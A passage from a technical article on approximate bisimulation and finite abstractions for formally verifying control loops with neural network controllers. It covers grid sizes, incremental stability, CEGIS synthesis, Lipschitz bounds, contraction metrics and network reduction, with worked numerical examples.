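|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 240 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 57,600 |
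| 3 | 64,000 | 512,000 | 13.8 million |
| 4 | 2.6 million | 41 million | 3.3 billion |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 262 billion | 190 trillion |

Halving ε multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ. A larger L also increases the number of cells, because a system that contracts more slowly needs smaller cells for the same ε. A model of a rigid body that moves and turns freely in space has 12 state variables, so even the grid in the coarsest column would have about 1.7·10¹⁹ cells.

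When a system contracts slowly, a grid abstraction can need many states even with two variables. Girard reports a grid abstraction of a voltage converter on a domain only 0.4 wide in each direction. Reaching ε = 0.05 required a half-width of 0.0003, which gave 936,000 states. Under the simple condition, this ratio of half-width to ε corresponds to L ≈ 0.994.

He reduced this to 6,000 states by letting the controller apply each mode for a longer or shorter time. Long steps contract more, so they can end on a coarse grid, and the algorithm uses finer grids only where the controller needs short steps. This makes grids practical in a few more dimensions. A model of a four-room building still had 232,000 states at ε = 0.2, even though the temperatures covered a range of only two degrees.

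Girard also describes an abstraction without a grid, in which each state is the list of the last N modes. This list approximately determines the current state because the influence of the past on an incrementally stable system fades over time. For a road traffic model with five variables, the abstraction had 59,000 states at ε = 0.1 and 531,000 at ε = 0.01. By comparison, making a five-dimensional grid ten times more precise would multiply its size by 100,000. But Girard's gridless approach relies on a varying input, which a closed loop with a fixed controller does not have.

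Long and colleagues compared the model's size with its accuracy in their three-variable example. Their cells are aligned with the eigenvectors of the matrix, and the model also branches for each sequence of inputs. Across their settings, the model's size varied by nearly nine orders of magnitude, while its accuracy varied by little more than one.

### Without incremental stability

A safety proof needs only one direction of the relation, so an engineer can drop the stability condition and instead give each grid point several successors, enough to cover every place the concrete system could go.

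Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010), in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions*, construct an abstraction for systems in which β may grow with time instead of shrinking. They show that this class includes any smooth control system on a bounded domain. Leaving inputs aside, the abstraction has an arrow from q to every grid point within β(ε, τ) + η of q's computed successor. If x is within ε of q, then x's successor is within β(ε, τ) of q's successor and within η of the nearest grid point. One of the arrows therefore always leads to that grid point, which matches x's successor for any ε ≥ η. In the other direction, they prove an alternating relation for use in controller design.

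The drawback is that the abstraction becomes less informative with every step. In the example x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.03, each grid point now has arrows to itself and to the next one. Ten steps after starting at 0.05, the abstraction could be at any of the 11 grid points from 0.05 to 1.05, whereas concrete states that start in the first cell are between 0.3 and 0.4. The proof remains sound, but false alarms become more likely.

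The many arrows also take up memory. Zamani and colleagues test the method by designing a controller that steers a vehicle, described by its position and heading, around obstacles to a target. Their abstraction has about 80,600 grid points and 49 inputs, and each combination of point and input has between 64 and 125 possible successors. They name the size of the abstraction as the method's main limitation.

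For safety alone, a one-way abstraction can nevertheless beat the bisimulation, even for a stable system. This depends on how tightly the arrows cover the true successors, and Zamani and colleagues note that any set that contains all of them is allowed. The example loop with 40 cells gives three different results:

| Abstraction with 40 cells | Lower bound on the concrete state | Verdict for x ≤ −0.02 |
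|---|---|---|
| One successor per grid point, ε = 0.083 | −0.033 | Undecided |
| All grid points within Lε + η = 0.07, ε = 0.05 | −0.1 | Undecided |
| All cells that the exact image of a cell meets | 0 | Safe |

In the second row, the successor of 0.05 is 0.01, but an arrow also leads from 0.05 to −0.05, which is only 0.06 away from 0.01. In the third row, f maps the cell from 0 to 0.1 to the interval from 0 to 0.02. A boundary point belongs to the cell above it, so no arrow leads from this cell below zero. This row proves what no bisimulation grid could for this loop, but it requires computing the image of a whole cell, which is easy here because f is linear on each cell.

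Unlike a one-way abstraction, the bisimulation can also prove that the system is unsafe. When a one-way abstraction reaches an unsafe cell, the cause may be a spurious transition.

### A precision that depends on the state

A uniform ε makes the grid equally fine everywhere, but safety usually requires a small error only near the unsafe set. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* therefore lets ε vary. The engineer specifies a function ε(x, q) that bounds the distance between related states x and q. The successors of a related pair must also be related. In a safety check, each reachable grid point must then be farther from the unsafe set than its own ε.

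This is enough to verify the example loop with 40 cells. The initial grid points have an error of at most 0.05, since no earlier error carries over. After one step, the error is at most 0.4·0.05 + 0.05 = 0.07. From then on, all related states are in [−1, 1], where the slope is only 0.2, so the error is at most 0.2·0.07 + 0.05 = 0.064. The lowest grid point is 0.05, so the concrete state can't fall below −0.014, and x ≤ −0.02 is unreachable. The proof with a uniform ε needed 80 cells because it applied the steepest slope everywhere.

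The paper's example is x(k+1) = 2x(k) on the domain [1, 16]. The distance between two trajectories doubles at each step, so the system is not δ-GAS. But the abstraction only has to follow trajectories until they leave the domain, which takes at most a few steps. For a uniform ε = 1, one can cut [8, 16] into four cells of width 2, cut [4, 8] into four cells of width 1 that map exactly onto them, and continue in this way down to [1, 2]. This partition introduces no rounding error and gives an abstraction with 16 states.

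Suppose the allowed error rises linearly from 0.5 at state 1 to 3 at state 13. A uniform abstraction would have to use the smallest value, 0.5, everywhere, which requires 32 states. With variable precision, the two cells [8, 10] and [10, 16] cover [8, 16], and halving them repeatedly covers the rest of the domain, for a total of 8 states.

On the unbounded domain [1, ∞), no uniform ε works for this system, for the same reason as with dx/dt = x. If the allowed error is a third of the abstract state, the cells [1, 2], [2, 4], [4, 8], ... are sufficient, with abstract states at 1.5, 3, 6, .... There are infinitely many cells, but a simple rule describes them all.

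### Which systems have such an abstraction

The existence theorem in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* uses incremental uniform boundedness (δ-UB), a weaker property than δ-GAS. A system is δ-UB if the distance between any two trajectories always stays below α(r), where r is their initial distance and α is a continuous function that increases from zero. Trajectories that start close together must stay close, but they don't have to converge.

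The theorem also requires an asymptotically stable equilibrium and a closed and bounded domain from which every trajectory converges to it. Under these conditions, a finite abstraction exists for any required precision. The first step of the proof is to choose cells so that, away from the equilibrium, a trajectory leaves its cell at every step and the abstraction has no cycles. A trajectory then passes through a limited number of cells before it nears the equilibrium, so it accumulates a limited number of rounding errors. Since α bounds how much each error can grow, small enough cells keep the total error within the required precision. Around the equilibrium, the proof uses a single region that trajectories never leave.

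A corollary replaces the equilibrium with the requirement that every trajectory eventually leaves the domain, as in the doubling example.

The paper's abstract claims the result for all δ-UB systems, which is too broad. A point that moves around a circle by one radian at each step is a counterexample. The distance between two points moving this way never changes, so the system is δ-UB. But a finite abstraction with one successor per state must eventually repeat itself, while the real point never returns to the same place and comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle. At some step the two are on nearly opposite sides, so the abstraction's precision can be no better than about the diameter of the circle.

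The paper also presents a system that it describes as stable but not δ-GAS:

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k), y(k+1) = 0.5·y(k) + 0.5·x(k)²,

with x between −0.5 and 3 and y between −0.5 and 5. As evidence, it points to two initial states with the same y and slightly different values of x above 2, whose distance grows at the first step. But δ-GAS allows distances to grow at first. The difference in x halves at every step, and adding up its effect on y shows that after k steps neither difference exceeds 13·0.5ᵏ times the larger initial one. The system is therefore δ-GAS on this domain by the paper's own definition. Over four steps, distances shrink by a factor of at least 0.8125, so even the simple grid condition has a solution if the abstraction records every fourth state. (The domain also needs to be larger, since the state (3, 5) moves to (1.5, 7), outside it.)

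The same applies to every system the main theorem covers. If all trajectories from a closed and bounded domain converge to one stable equilibrium, the distances between them go to zero at a common rate, and α keeps them small when the initial distance is small. These two properties give a function β for that domain. Only the corollary goes beyond δ-GAS. In practice, the paper's more useful contribution may be an algorithm that doesn't require finding β or V.

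### Finding the cells with counterexamples

The algorithm uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), in which a learner proposes a solution from samples and a verifier either proves it correct or returns a point where it fails. Other methods represent the relation itself with a neural network.

1. **Sample.** Choose some thousands of states and compute their successors.
2. **Place the abstract states.** A standard clustering algorithm groups samples that are close together and have similar successors, and the centres of the groups become the abstract states. Samples can count for more where the engineer wants a smaller error. Each cell contains the states closest to its centre, and the arrows follow from rounding as before.
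3. **Propose a relation.** The learner enlarges each cell around its centre by a factor θ ≥ 1, and the enlarged cell contains all concrete states related to that centre. For every sample in an enlarged cell, the successor must be in the enlarged cell that the arrow leads to, and no enlarged cell may exceed its allowed error.
4. **Verify.** An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution, searches the whole domain for a state that breaks the rule. If it proves that there is none, the algorithm is finished. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and the algorithm returns to step 3.
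5. **Refine.** If the learner can't find suitable factors, the algorithm splits the failing cell and all cells that lead to it, rebuilds the arrows, and tries again.

Since θ is at least 1, the enlarged cells cover the domain. The factor for a cell depends only on the cells that lead to it, so the algorithm can process cells after the ones that lead to them and handle unconnected parts of the abstraction in parallel. If cells form a cycle, it has to solve for their factors together.

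After a refinement, only the split cells and the cells that follow from them need new factors. For the system with the x² term, starting with 400 abstract states took 118 seconds and needed no refinement. Starting with 300 states led to one failure, but after refinement the algorithm finished with 358 states in 90 seconds.

#### How small the abstractions are

For a linear system with two variables, a textbook grid based on a Lyapunov function needs 400 states for ε = 0.5. The CEGIS algorithm found an abstraction with 171 states in about 17 seconds. Its worst error is probably about 0.4, because the paper describes the worst-case resolution as "20% higher than the desired value" and uses "higher resolution" to mean a smaller error. Step 3 also rejects any cell whose error is above the limit.

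The figure of 400 cells is higher than a uniform grid needs. With straight-line distances, L = 0.828 for this system, and applying Lε + η ≤ ε directly gives 17 cells along each axis, or 289 in total. A uniform grid with ε = 0.4 would need 441 cells. The algorithm still produces clearly fewer cells.

A second comparison, with an older method by Tazaki and Imura that also adapts the cells to the system, is less favourable to the algorithm. The test system rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.566, and ε is constant. The last column adds a uniform grid calculated from the simple condition.

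| ε | CEGIS algorithm | Tazaki and Imura | Uniform grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 152 states, 9.6 s | 60 states, 1.5 s | 121 states |
| 0.2 | 203 states, 8.6 s | 124 states, 10.0 s | 289 states |
| 0.1 | 1,431 states, 93.4 s | 491 states, 148.2 s | 1,089 states |

The older method gives the smallest abstraction in every row, although the CEGIS algorithm is faster for the two smaller values of ε. In two of the three rows, the CEGIS abstraction is larger than the uniform grid. This test doesn't show the benefit of variable precision, because ε is constant. But the older method needs local linear approximations for nonlinear systems, so it doesn't apply to a system with kinks. The CEGIS algorithm handled one such system in 56 seconds.

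All the benchmarks have only two variables. Verification takes most of the running time, and the paper reports that it scales poorly with dimension. The solver can usually handle polynomials of degree below four in fewer than about six to eight variables, but for nonlinear systems its search may never end. The algorithm may also run forever if no enlarged cell around the equilibrium has a shape that keeps trajectories inside. If the algorithm finishes, it has proven the relation for the whole domain.

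## Why neural network controllers make the construction difficult

The four-neuron controller is an easy case because its closed loop has three linear pieces, its steepest slope is 0.4, and every trajectory converges to 0. Training rarely produces such a loop, because it usually rewards average performance, which can be good even if the controller amplifies small differences in some places. Some of the resulting difficulties only make the computed precision ε too large, and a better calculation can remove them. Others mean that no approximate bisimulation with a small ε exists, so the engineer has to settle for a weaker result.

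### Steep stretches

Suppose retraining adds two units to the controller, −1.7·ReLU(x − 1.4) + 1.7·ReLU(x − 1.5). Between 1.4 and 1.5, g now has a slope of −0.6 − 1.7 = −2.3, so the closed loop has a slope of 1 − 2.3 = −1.3. L is now 1.3, and the grid condition Lε + η ≤ ε has no solution.

An engineer can still bound the error for a limited number of steps. With 40 cells, the error starts at 0.05 or less, and each step multiplies it by at most 1.3 and adds at most 0.05. The bound after ten steps is 2.82, which is useless because a model that always outputs 0 has an error of at most 2 on the domain [−2, 2].

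The same happens in continuous time. If the right-hand side of a differential equation has a Lipschitz constant of 5, the distance between two trajectories can grow by a factor of e^(5t), which is about 148 after one second. But this bound is the same whether trajectories move apart or together. The equations dx/dt = 5x and dx/dt = −5x both have a Lipschitz constant of 5, yet the second shrinks distances by a factor of about 148 in one second.

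For the retrained loop, only the bound fails. One step takes every state in [−2, 2] into [−0.6, 0.43], so a trajectory can be in the steep stretch only at the start. With the slope taken where the trajectory is at each step, the error is at most 1.3·0.05 + 0.05 = 0.115 after one step, 0.2·0.115 + 0.05 = 0.073 after two, and less after that, so ε = 0.115 holds for all time.

Another remedy is to measure distance differently. Suppose we count length within the interval from 1.4 to 1.5 as 3.25 times its usual value. A step from this interval multiplies the ordinary distance between two states by 1.3, but it takes them to a part of the domain where length counts normally, so the new distance is 1.3/3.25 = 0.4 times the old one. With this measure, every step shrinks distances to at most 0.4 times their previous value. A distance that depends on position and shrinks along all trajectories is called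 a contraction metric.

Neither remedy works if trajectories stay where the loop is steep. Suppose the slope of −2.3 is around 0 instead, so that f(x) = −1.3x between −1 and 1, with f(x) = −1.3 above 1 and f(x) = 1.3 below −1. A trajectory from 0.01 then changes sign and grows by 30 per cent at each step, and from step 19 it alternates between −1.3 and 1.3. A trajectory from −0.01 does the same with the opposite signs. The two then stay 2.6 apart, so they do not converge in any metric.

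In larger systems, trajectories may keep separating without settling into a cycle. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests for this in simulated robots by estimating the Lyapunov exponent λ, where the distance between two very close trajectories grows roughly as e^(λt). The exponent was positive for every deep reinforcement learning method tested on a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah". These estimates come from a sample of simulated runs, so they don't prove that the loops are chaotic.

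If the closed-loop dynamics are chaotic, a small error bound ε can hold only for a limited time. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) puts the horizon for useful predictions at about 1/λ, where λ is the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. A finer abstraction extends this horizon very little. With λ = 1 per second, an error of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in about 4.6 seconds, and making the initial error ten times smaller adds only 2.3 seconds.

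### Several attractors

An attractor is a state or cycle that nearby trajectories settle into. If two trajectories settle into different attractors, the system can't be δ-GAS, because δ-GAS requires the distance between any two trajectories to go to zero. A single cycle also rules it out, since two trajectories can follow the same cycle out of step, as in the loop that alternates between −1.3 and 1.3.

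Because that loop has several long-term behaviours, no finite abstraction is approximately bisimilar to it with a precision below 0.65 if trajectories can start anywhere near 0. Suppose the abstraction has 1,000 states and one successor per state. Some concrete trajectories start so close to 0 that they stay near it for more than 1,000 steps. By then the abstraction has repeated a state, so it keeps cycling through the same outputs, while the concrete system moves on to ±1.3. One abstract output must therefore be within ε of both 0 and 1.3 (or −1.3), so ε must be at least 0.65. Giving abstract states several successors doesn't help, because in a bisimulation the concrete system would have to match all of them, and it has only one move.

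In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) looked for unwanted cycles in two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. They searched for trajectories with very poor scores, then tried to prove that a cycle exists nearby. The proofs use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it.

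Most of the cycles they proved occur with simple formulas as controllers, not with deep networks. One formula for the pendulum scored −150 on average in its original simulator and −703 when they changed only the numerical method, and they proved that it has cycles that never reach the upright position. The deep network's score hardly changed (−149 and −138), and they found no stable cycle for it. On the cart task, they did prove cycles for the deep network, but these are small oscillations around the target. Such a cycle still rules out δ-GAS, although it may reduce precision only slightly if ε just has to cover the width of the oscillation.

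The usual partial solution is a local guarantee, which covers only some initial states. In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it unlikely that a network controller stabilises a system from every initial state, and regard local guarantees as mostly sufficient. In the alternating loop, for example, all trajectories that start in [0.5, 2] coincide from step four onwards, so excluding the states near 0 from the initial set removes the long-run difficulty.

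Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) show in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* how to compute a suitable region for a linear plant with a network controller. They bound each activation function only over the inputs it can receive. For instance, tanh(v) lies between 0 and v for all positive v, but if v is also at most 1, it lies between 0.76v and v. With these tighter bounds, a semidefinite program can find an ellipsoid from which every trajectory converges to the target state. As noted for the multi-resolution theorem, convergence from a closed and bounded region to one stable equilibrium implies that a suitable β exists there. A finite abstraction therefore exists for any precision, although the program doesn't compute β.

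### Controllers that jump

Many controllers choose from a fixed list of actions. The network scores each action, and the controller applies the one with the highest score. The scores change gradually with the state, but the action changes abruptly at a decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal.

Suppose the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) allows only the actions −0.5 and 0.5, and the controller outputs −0.5 when x is 0 or more and 0.5 when x is negative. The states 0.001 and −0.001 then move to −0.499 and 0.499, so one step multiplies the distance between them by 499. This factor grows without bound as the two states approach 0 from opposite sides, so no finite L exists.

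This rules out any relation that pairs all states up to ε apart, but a different relation may still work. If we divide the domain [−2, 2) into 40 equal cells, the decision boundary lies exactly between two cells, and each step moves each cell exactly onto another. We can then pair each state only with the grid point of its own cell, and the precision stays at 0.05 at every step.

This example depends on a convenient grid. In general, the engineer has to cut the cells along the decision boundary and along the set of states that reach it in one step, because trajectories on either side of that set separate a step later. The same applies to the states that reach the boundary in two steps, three steps and so on, so the cutting may never end.

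A one-way abstraction avoids the problem by including the successors under both actions for every cell that the boundary crosses. With 41 cells, the middle cell runs from about −0.05 to 0.05, so it needs transitions to cells around −0.5 and 0.5.

### No template for the bisimulation function

Linear systems have a template for V, the quadratic form √(sᵀMs), but no comparable template works for networks in general. A ReLU network is linear only within regions where no unit switches, and V must not increase in any of these regions.

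A single layer of n units with d inputs can have up to C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n units. This limit is five for the four-neuron controller, which has three regions. For 100 units and six inputs, the limit is about 1.27 billion. A given network may have far fewer, but *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting them is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. The count also depends on whether a region is defined by which units are active or by the formula they produce. In the four-neuron controller, four different combinations of units are active as x goes from −2 to 2, but two of them produce the same formula, −0.8x.

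Verification tools don't have to list the regions, but the underlying problem is still hard. For ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies other linear constraints. "Yes" answers are easy to check, because once we know which units are active, the network is linear and a linear program can find a suitable input in polynomial time. But all known algorithms for the full problem take exponential time in the worst case.

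The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a standard hard problem, 3-SAT. This asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The encoding has two parts:

- Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero forces x to be either false (0) or true (1).
- For each clause, let s be the sum of its terms, with "not x" written as 1 − x. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is then 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.

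The network can output 1 for every clause exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Analyzing the network together with a plant is also hard. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) cites proofs that deciding whether a closed loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron.

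No known method quickly finds or checks a bisimulation function for every network, although these difficulties don't rule out that one exists. In practice, tools calculate bounds guaranteed to contain the network's output, and divide the domain into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose.

### Loose Lipschitz bounds

The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the norms of its weight matrices. In the four-neuron controller, the input weights are (1, 1, −1, −1), with norm 2, and the output weights are (−0.8, 0.2, 0.8, −0.2), with norm 1.17. The product is 2.33, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0.8. The overestimates multiply across layers, so a factor of 2 per layer becomes a factor of 256 over eight layers.

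LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues proposed in 2019, bounds the Lipschitz constant more tightly. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that LipSDP turns limits on the slopes of the activation functions into a semidefinite program. For ReLU, the slope between any two inputs is between 0 and 1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) requires one of the program's matrices to be diagonal because the version with a full matrix has counterexamples.

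For the four-neuron controller, the diagonal version gives 1.6. The slopes of the four units, multiplied by their weights, contribute up to −0.8, 0.2, −0.8 and 0.2, and the worst case has both −0.8 terms fully active. These two terms can't both be active at the same state, because one unit is active only for positive x and the other only for negative x.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative method with polynomial running time, but reports severe scaling problems for the deep and wide networks used in practice. Multiplying norms takes far less computation. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) aims for sharper bounds by considering only the inputs in a given region.

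Even the exact Lipschitz constant of the controller does not give a tight bound on the slope of x + g(x). If we know only that the slope of g is between −0.8 and 0.8, the slope of x + g(x) could be as high as 1.8. The controller stabilises the plant because its slope is negative, and the Lipschitz constant does not include the sign. The table compares the values of L that the engineer would get for the original closed loop.

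| Method | Possible slopes of g | L for the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | −2.33 to 2.33 | 3.33 |
| LipSDP | −1.6 to 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | −0.8 to 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Signed slopes, whole domain | −1.6 to 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Signed slopes, [−2, 0] and [0, 2] separately | −0.8 to −0.6 | 0.4 |

Only the last method gives an L below 1, which the grid abstraction needs. It succeeds because two of the four units are always off in each half of the domain. The difficulty therefore affects only the bound, and splitting the domain in two removes it here. With more variables, the number of pieces can grow as fast as the number of grid cells.

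### Certifying contraction

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 combine signed slopes with a contraction metric. In more than one dimension, the metric is a matrix M(x) that sets how much a small displacement counts in each direction. Let A(x) be the Jacobian of the closed loop dx/dt = f(x), the matrix of all its slopes. The loop contracts at rate λ in a region if

Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM ≤ 0

at every state in the region, where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along a trajectory. For a constant M and λ = 0, this is the inequality AᵀM + MA ≤ 0 for quadratic bisimulation functions.

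Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, trains a controller and a metric together, both as neural networks, for an inverted pendulum. The method divides the domain into at least 256 boxes, computes an interval for every entry of the matrix inequality in each box, and trains until the intervals guarantee that the inequality holds in every box. The final region covers angles up to 160 degrees from upright and speeds up to 5.33. However, a grid abstraction needs distances in the metric to shrink. Davydov sets λ to zero in the derivation for simplicity, and a certificate with λ = 0 proves only that these distances don't grow.

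*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) extends this approach to a quadrotor with ten state variables and a rate of 0.1. Training with 100 boxes took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. A sampling-based proof would have needed far too many points.

Much of the improvement comes from how Harapanahalli and colleagues write the inequality. Bounding methods treat each occurrence of a variable as independent, so for x between 0 and 1 they may conclude that x − x is between −1 and 1. In a one-dimensional example, the usual form of the inequality gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which is too wide to prove contraction, while the algebraically equal rewritten form gives −5 to 0, which proves it. The same effect limited the earlier search for cycles. On the cart task, Cyranka and colleagues could not compute rigorous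 scores for the deep network's worst trajectories, because the intervals widened too much over its 400- and 300-unit layers and the length of the run.

Both of these contraction methods need a Jacobian, which a ReLU network doesn't have at its kinks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, avoid derivatives by comparing the distance between two nearby states before and after one step. They prove that if this distance shrinks by a fixed factor for all nearby pairs in a connected region that trajectories can't leave, the system contracts throughout the region. They check this condition with the network verifier α,β-CROWN and report the first verified neural contraction metric for a pendulum with a network controller that takes the state as input. The theorem requires a continuous closed loop, so it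 doesn't cover controllers that jump between actions.

#### What a certificate gives the engineer

A contraction certificate for a region doesn't automatically bound the distance between two trajectories. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, points out that the bound comes from following a curve of states between the two starting points, so every state on that curve must stay in the region, not only the two at its ends. This is guaranteed if the region is convex and trajectories never leave it. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave the second condition to future work, and some trajectories in their simulations left the region before returning.

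If the requirement holds, the distance between two trajectories is at most √(b/a)·e^(−λt) times its initial value, where a and b are bounds on M. For the quadrotor, a = 1, b = 50 and λ = 0.1 per second, so distances could first grow by a factor of 7.1, and the bound falls below the initial distance only after 19.6 seconds. Measuring errors in the learned metric allows a sampling time shorter than this. With a sampling time of one second, ε is about 74 times the distance from a cell's centre to its corner. In ten dimensions this distance is √10 times half the cell's side, so ε is about 235 times half the side. For ε = 1, a grid over the three position coordinates alone, each ranging from −10 to 10, would need about 13 billion cells. The certificate is more useful for comparing the quadrotor with another continuous model or a planned path.

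A failed check also doesn't prove that the metric is invalid. Preciado's method tests the inequality at grid points and adds a margin for the states in between. If the inequality holds everywhere by 0.01 but the margin is 0.02, the method rejects a valid metric. The method would accept it with a finer grid, but the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. By Preciado's formula, a problem that needs 16 points per axis in two dimensions (256 in total) needs 33 per axis in ten dimensions (about 1.5·10¹⁵ in total). Simple metrics are worth trying first, since a constant M was enough for two of the test cases.

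### Cameras and other sensors

So far, we have assumed that the network receives the state itself. A network that controls a vehicle from camera images instead receives thousands of pixel values, which depend on the light, the weather and everything else in view as well as the vehicle's state. No equation gives the image for each state, so the closed loop isn't fully defined and we can't relate an abstraction to it.

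*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera on its wing. Like earlier work on the same system, the paper replaces the camera with a generative network. This network takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. It produces an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels, reduced from 200 by 360 colour pixels. The image generator and controller together form one ReLU network with four inputs, which is small enough to analyse.

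ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divide the states of a taxiing aircraft into cells and approximate the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error term that covers the difference. They draw arrows from each cell to every cell the aircraft could reach from it, which gives a one-way abstraction that covers unlimited time. Earlier work on the taxiing aircraft assumed one control action per second. With more frequent control, the region it could prove safe shrank, because every step adds abstraction error. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid this by treating the control as continuous.

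With a sensor model, the relation can hold as before, but the concrete system now includes generated images. The proof does not cover a real image that makes the controller steer in a way that no generated image does. Engineers can partly address this by bounding the sensing error and treating it as a disturbance. The taxiing controller estimates the aircraft's position p and heading error θ from the image, then steers by −0.74p − 0.44θ. If the position estimate is wrong by at most 0.5, that error changes the steering command by at most 0.37, and the abstraction can allow for this. But engineers can measure the estimation error only on recorded images, so the bound may fail in new conditions.

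Lidar measures distances with laser beams, so its readings are easier to calculate from a map, but they can still jump. If a beam hits the corner of a wall 2 metres away, a tiny movement of the vehicle can make the beam miss the corner and hit another wall 10 metres away. The closed loop can then be discontinuous even if the network is continuous, and the abstraction needs several successors wherever this can happen.

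## Changing the controller so that it can be abstracted

The difficulties so far come from treating the trained network as fixed. An engineer who can change the controller can replace it with a smaller network, train a new network to copy a controller that already has a safety proof, or restrict what training can produce.

A smaller network can help whether the engineer installs it in the vehicle or uses it only to analyze the original. If the engineer installs it, its closed loop becomes the concrete system and is the only one that has to be verified. Otherwise, the proof also requires a bound on the distance between the trajectories of the two closed loops. The same kind of bound can help the engineer reuse the old network's safety proof for a retrained network.

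### Merging neurons

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) applies bisimulation to a network's neurons by sorting those in each layer into groups. Two neurons can share a group if they have the same activation function, the same constant term and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. Neurons in a group then always have equal outputs, so replacing them with one neuron whose outgoing weights are the sums of theirs gives a smaller network that computes exactly the same function.

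Many networks contain few such duplicates, so Prabhakar also lets the constants and total weights within a group differ by up to a tolerance. The merged neuron takes its values from one member of the group, and the choice can matter a great deal. In the four-neuron controller, the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) have the same incoming weight, but their constants are 0 and −1. A tolerance of 1 allows them to merge, along with the two units for negative x. If the merged units keep the constant 0, the controller becomes −0.6x, which differs from g by at most 0.2 on [−2, 2]. If they keep −1, the controller outputs zero everywhere between −1 and 1 and differs from g by up to 0.8.

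Prabhakar's formula bounds the difference between the outputs, but the bound grows quickly with depth. For ReLU networks, each layer multiplies the error by 2a, where a is the number of neurons per layer times the largest weight. (The published formula has 2/a in one place, but its derivation gives 2a.) With 50 neurons per layer and weights up to 1, the factor is 100. The paper has no experiments.

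### Computing the output gap

A more precise approach is to compute the output gap δ, the largest difference between the outputs of two controllers given the same input. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) does this by joining the two networks into one. Both halves receive the same input, extra layers pad the shallower half without changing its values, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. A reachability tool then bounds the outputs of the joined network, which bounds δ regardless of how the smaller network was made.

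The tool has to account for both halves sharing an input. The true gap on [−2, 2] between the four-neuron controller and the smaller controller −0.8x, written with two ReLU units, is 0.2, but bounding each of the six ReLU terms separately and adding the results gives 3.4.

Xiang and Shao tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Xiang and Shao compressed 27 of these networks to two hidden layers of ten neurons, then checked one safety property on the compressed versions, enlarging the unsafe set by δ.

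| Result with the compressed network | Networks | Output gap δ | Time to verify the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 s |
| Undecided, original is safe | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 s |
| Undecided, original is unsafe | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 s |

Checking all 27 compressed networks took 13 seconds, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. But the nine undecided cases still required verifying the original networks, which brought the total to about 1,805 seconds, a saving of 19 per cent. The saving is small because the networks that took longest to verify also had the largest gaps after compression.

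These times don't include computing δ, which requires a reachability analysis of a joined network that contains the original. For a single property, that analysis may take as long as verifying the original directly. Compression is more promising if the engineer can reuse δ many times, as in a closed loop, where the controller runs at every step.

### From the output gap to the closed loop

Xiang and Shao call their relation an approximate bisimulation, but like Prabhakar's, it compares two static functions, each of which maps an input to an output once. In a closed loop, the two controllers receive the same state only at the first step, because their different outputs then lead to different states.

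Two controllers with a small output gap can therefore produce very different closed-loop behaviour. For example, the controllers −0.01x and 0.01x for the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) differ by at most 0.04 on [−2, 2], but the first closed loop multiplies the state by 0.99 at each step and the second by 1.01. If both start at 1, they are at 0.50 and 1.99 after 69 steps, and the second leaves the domain at the next step.

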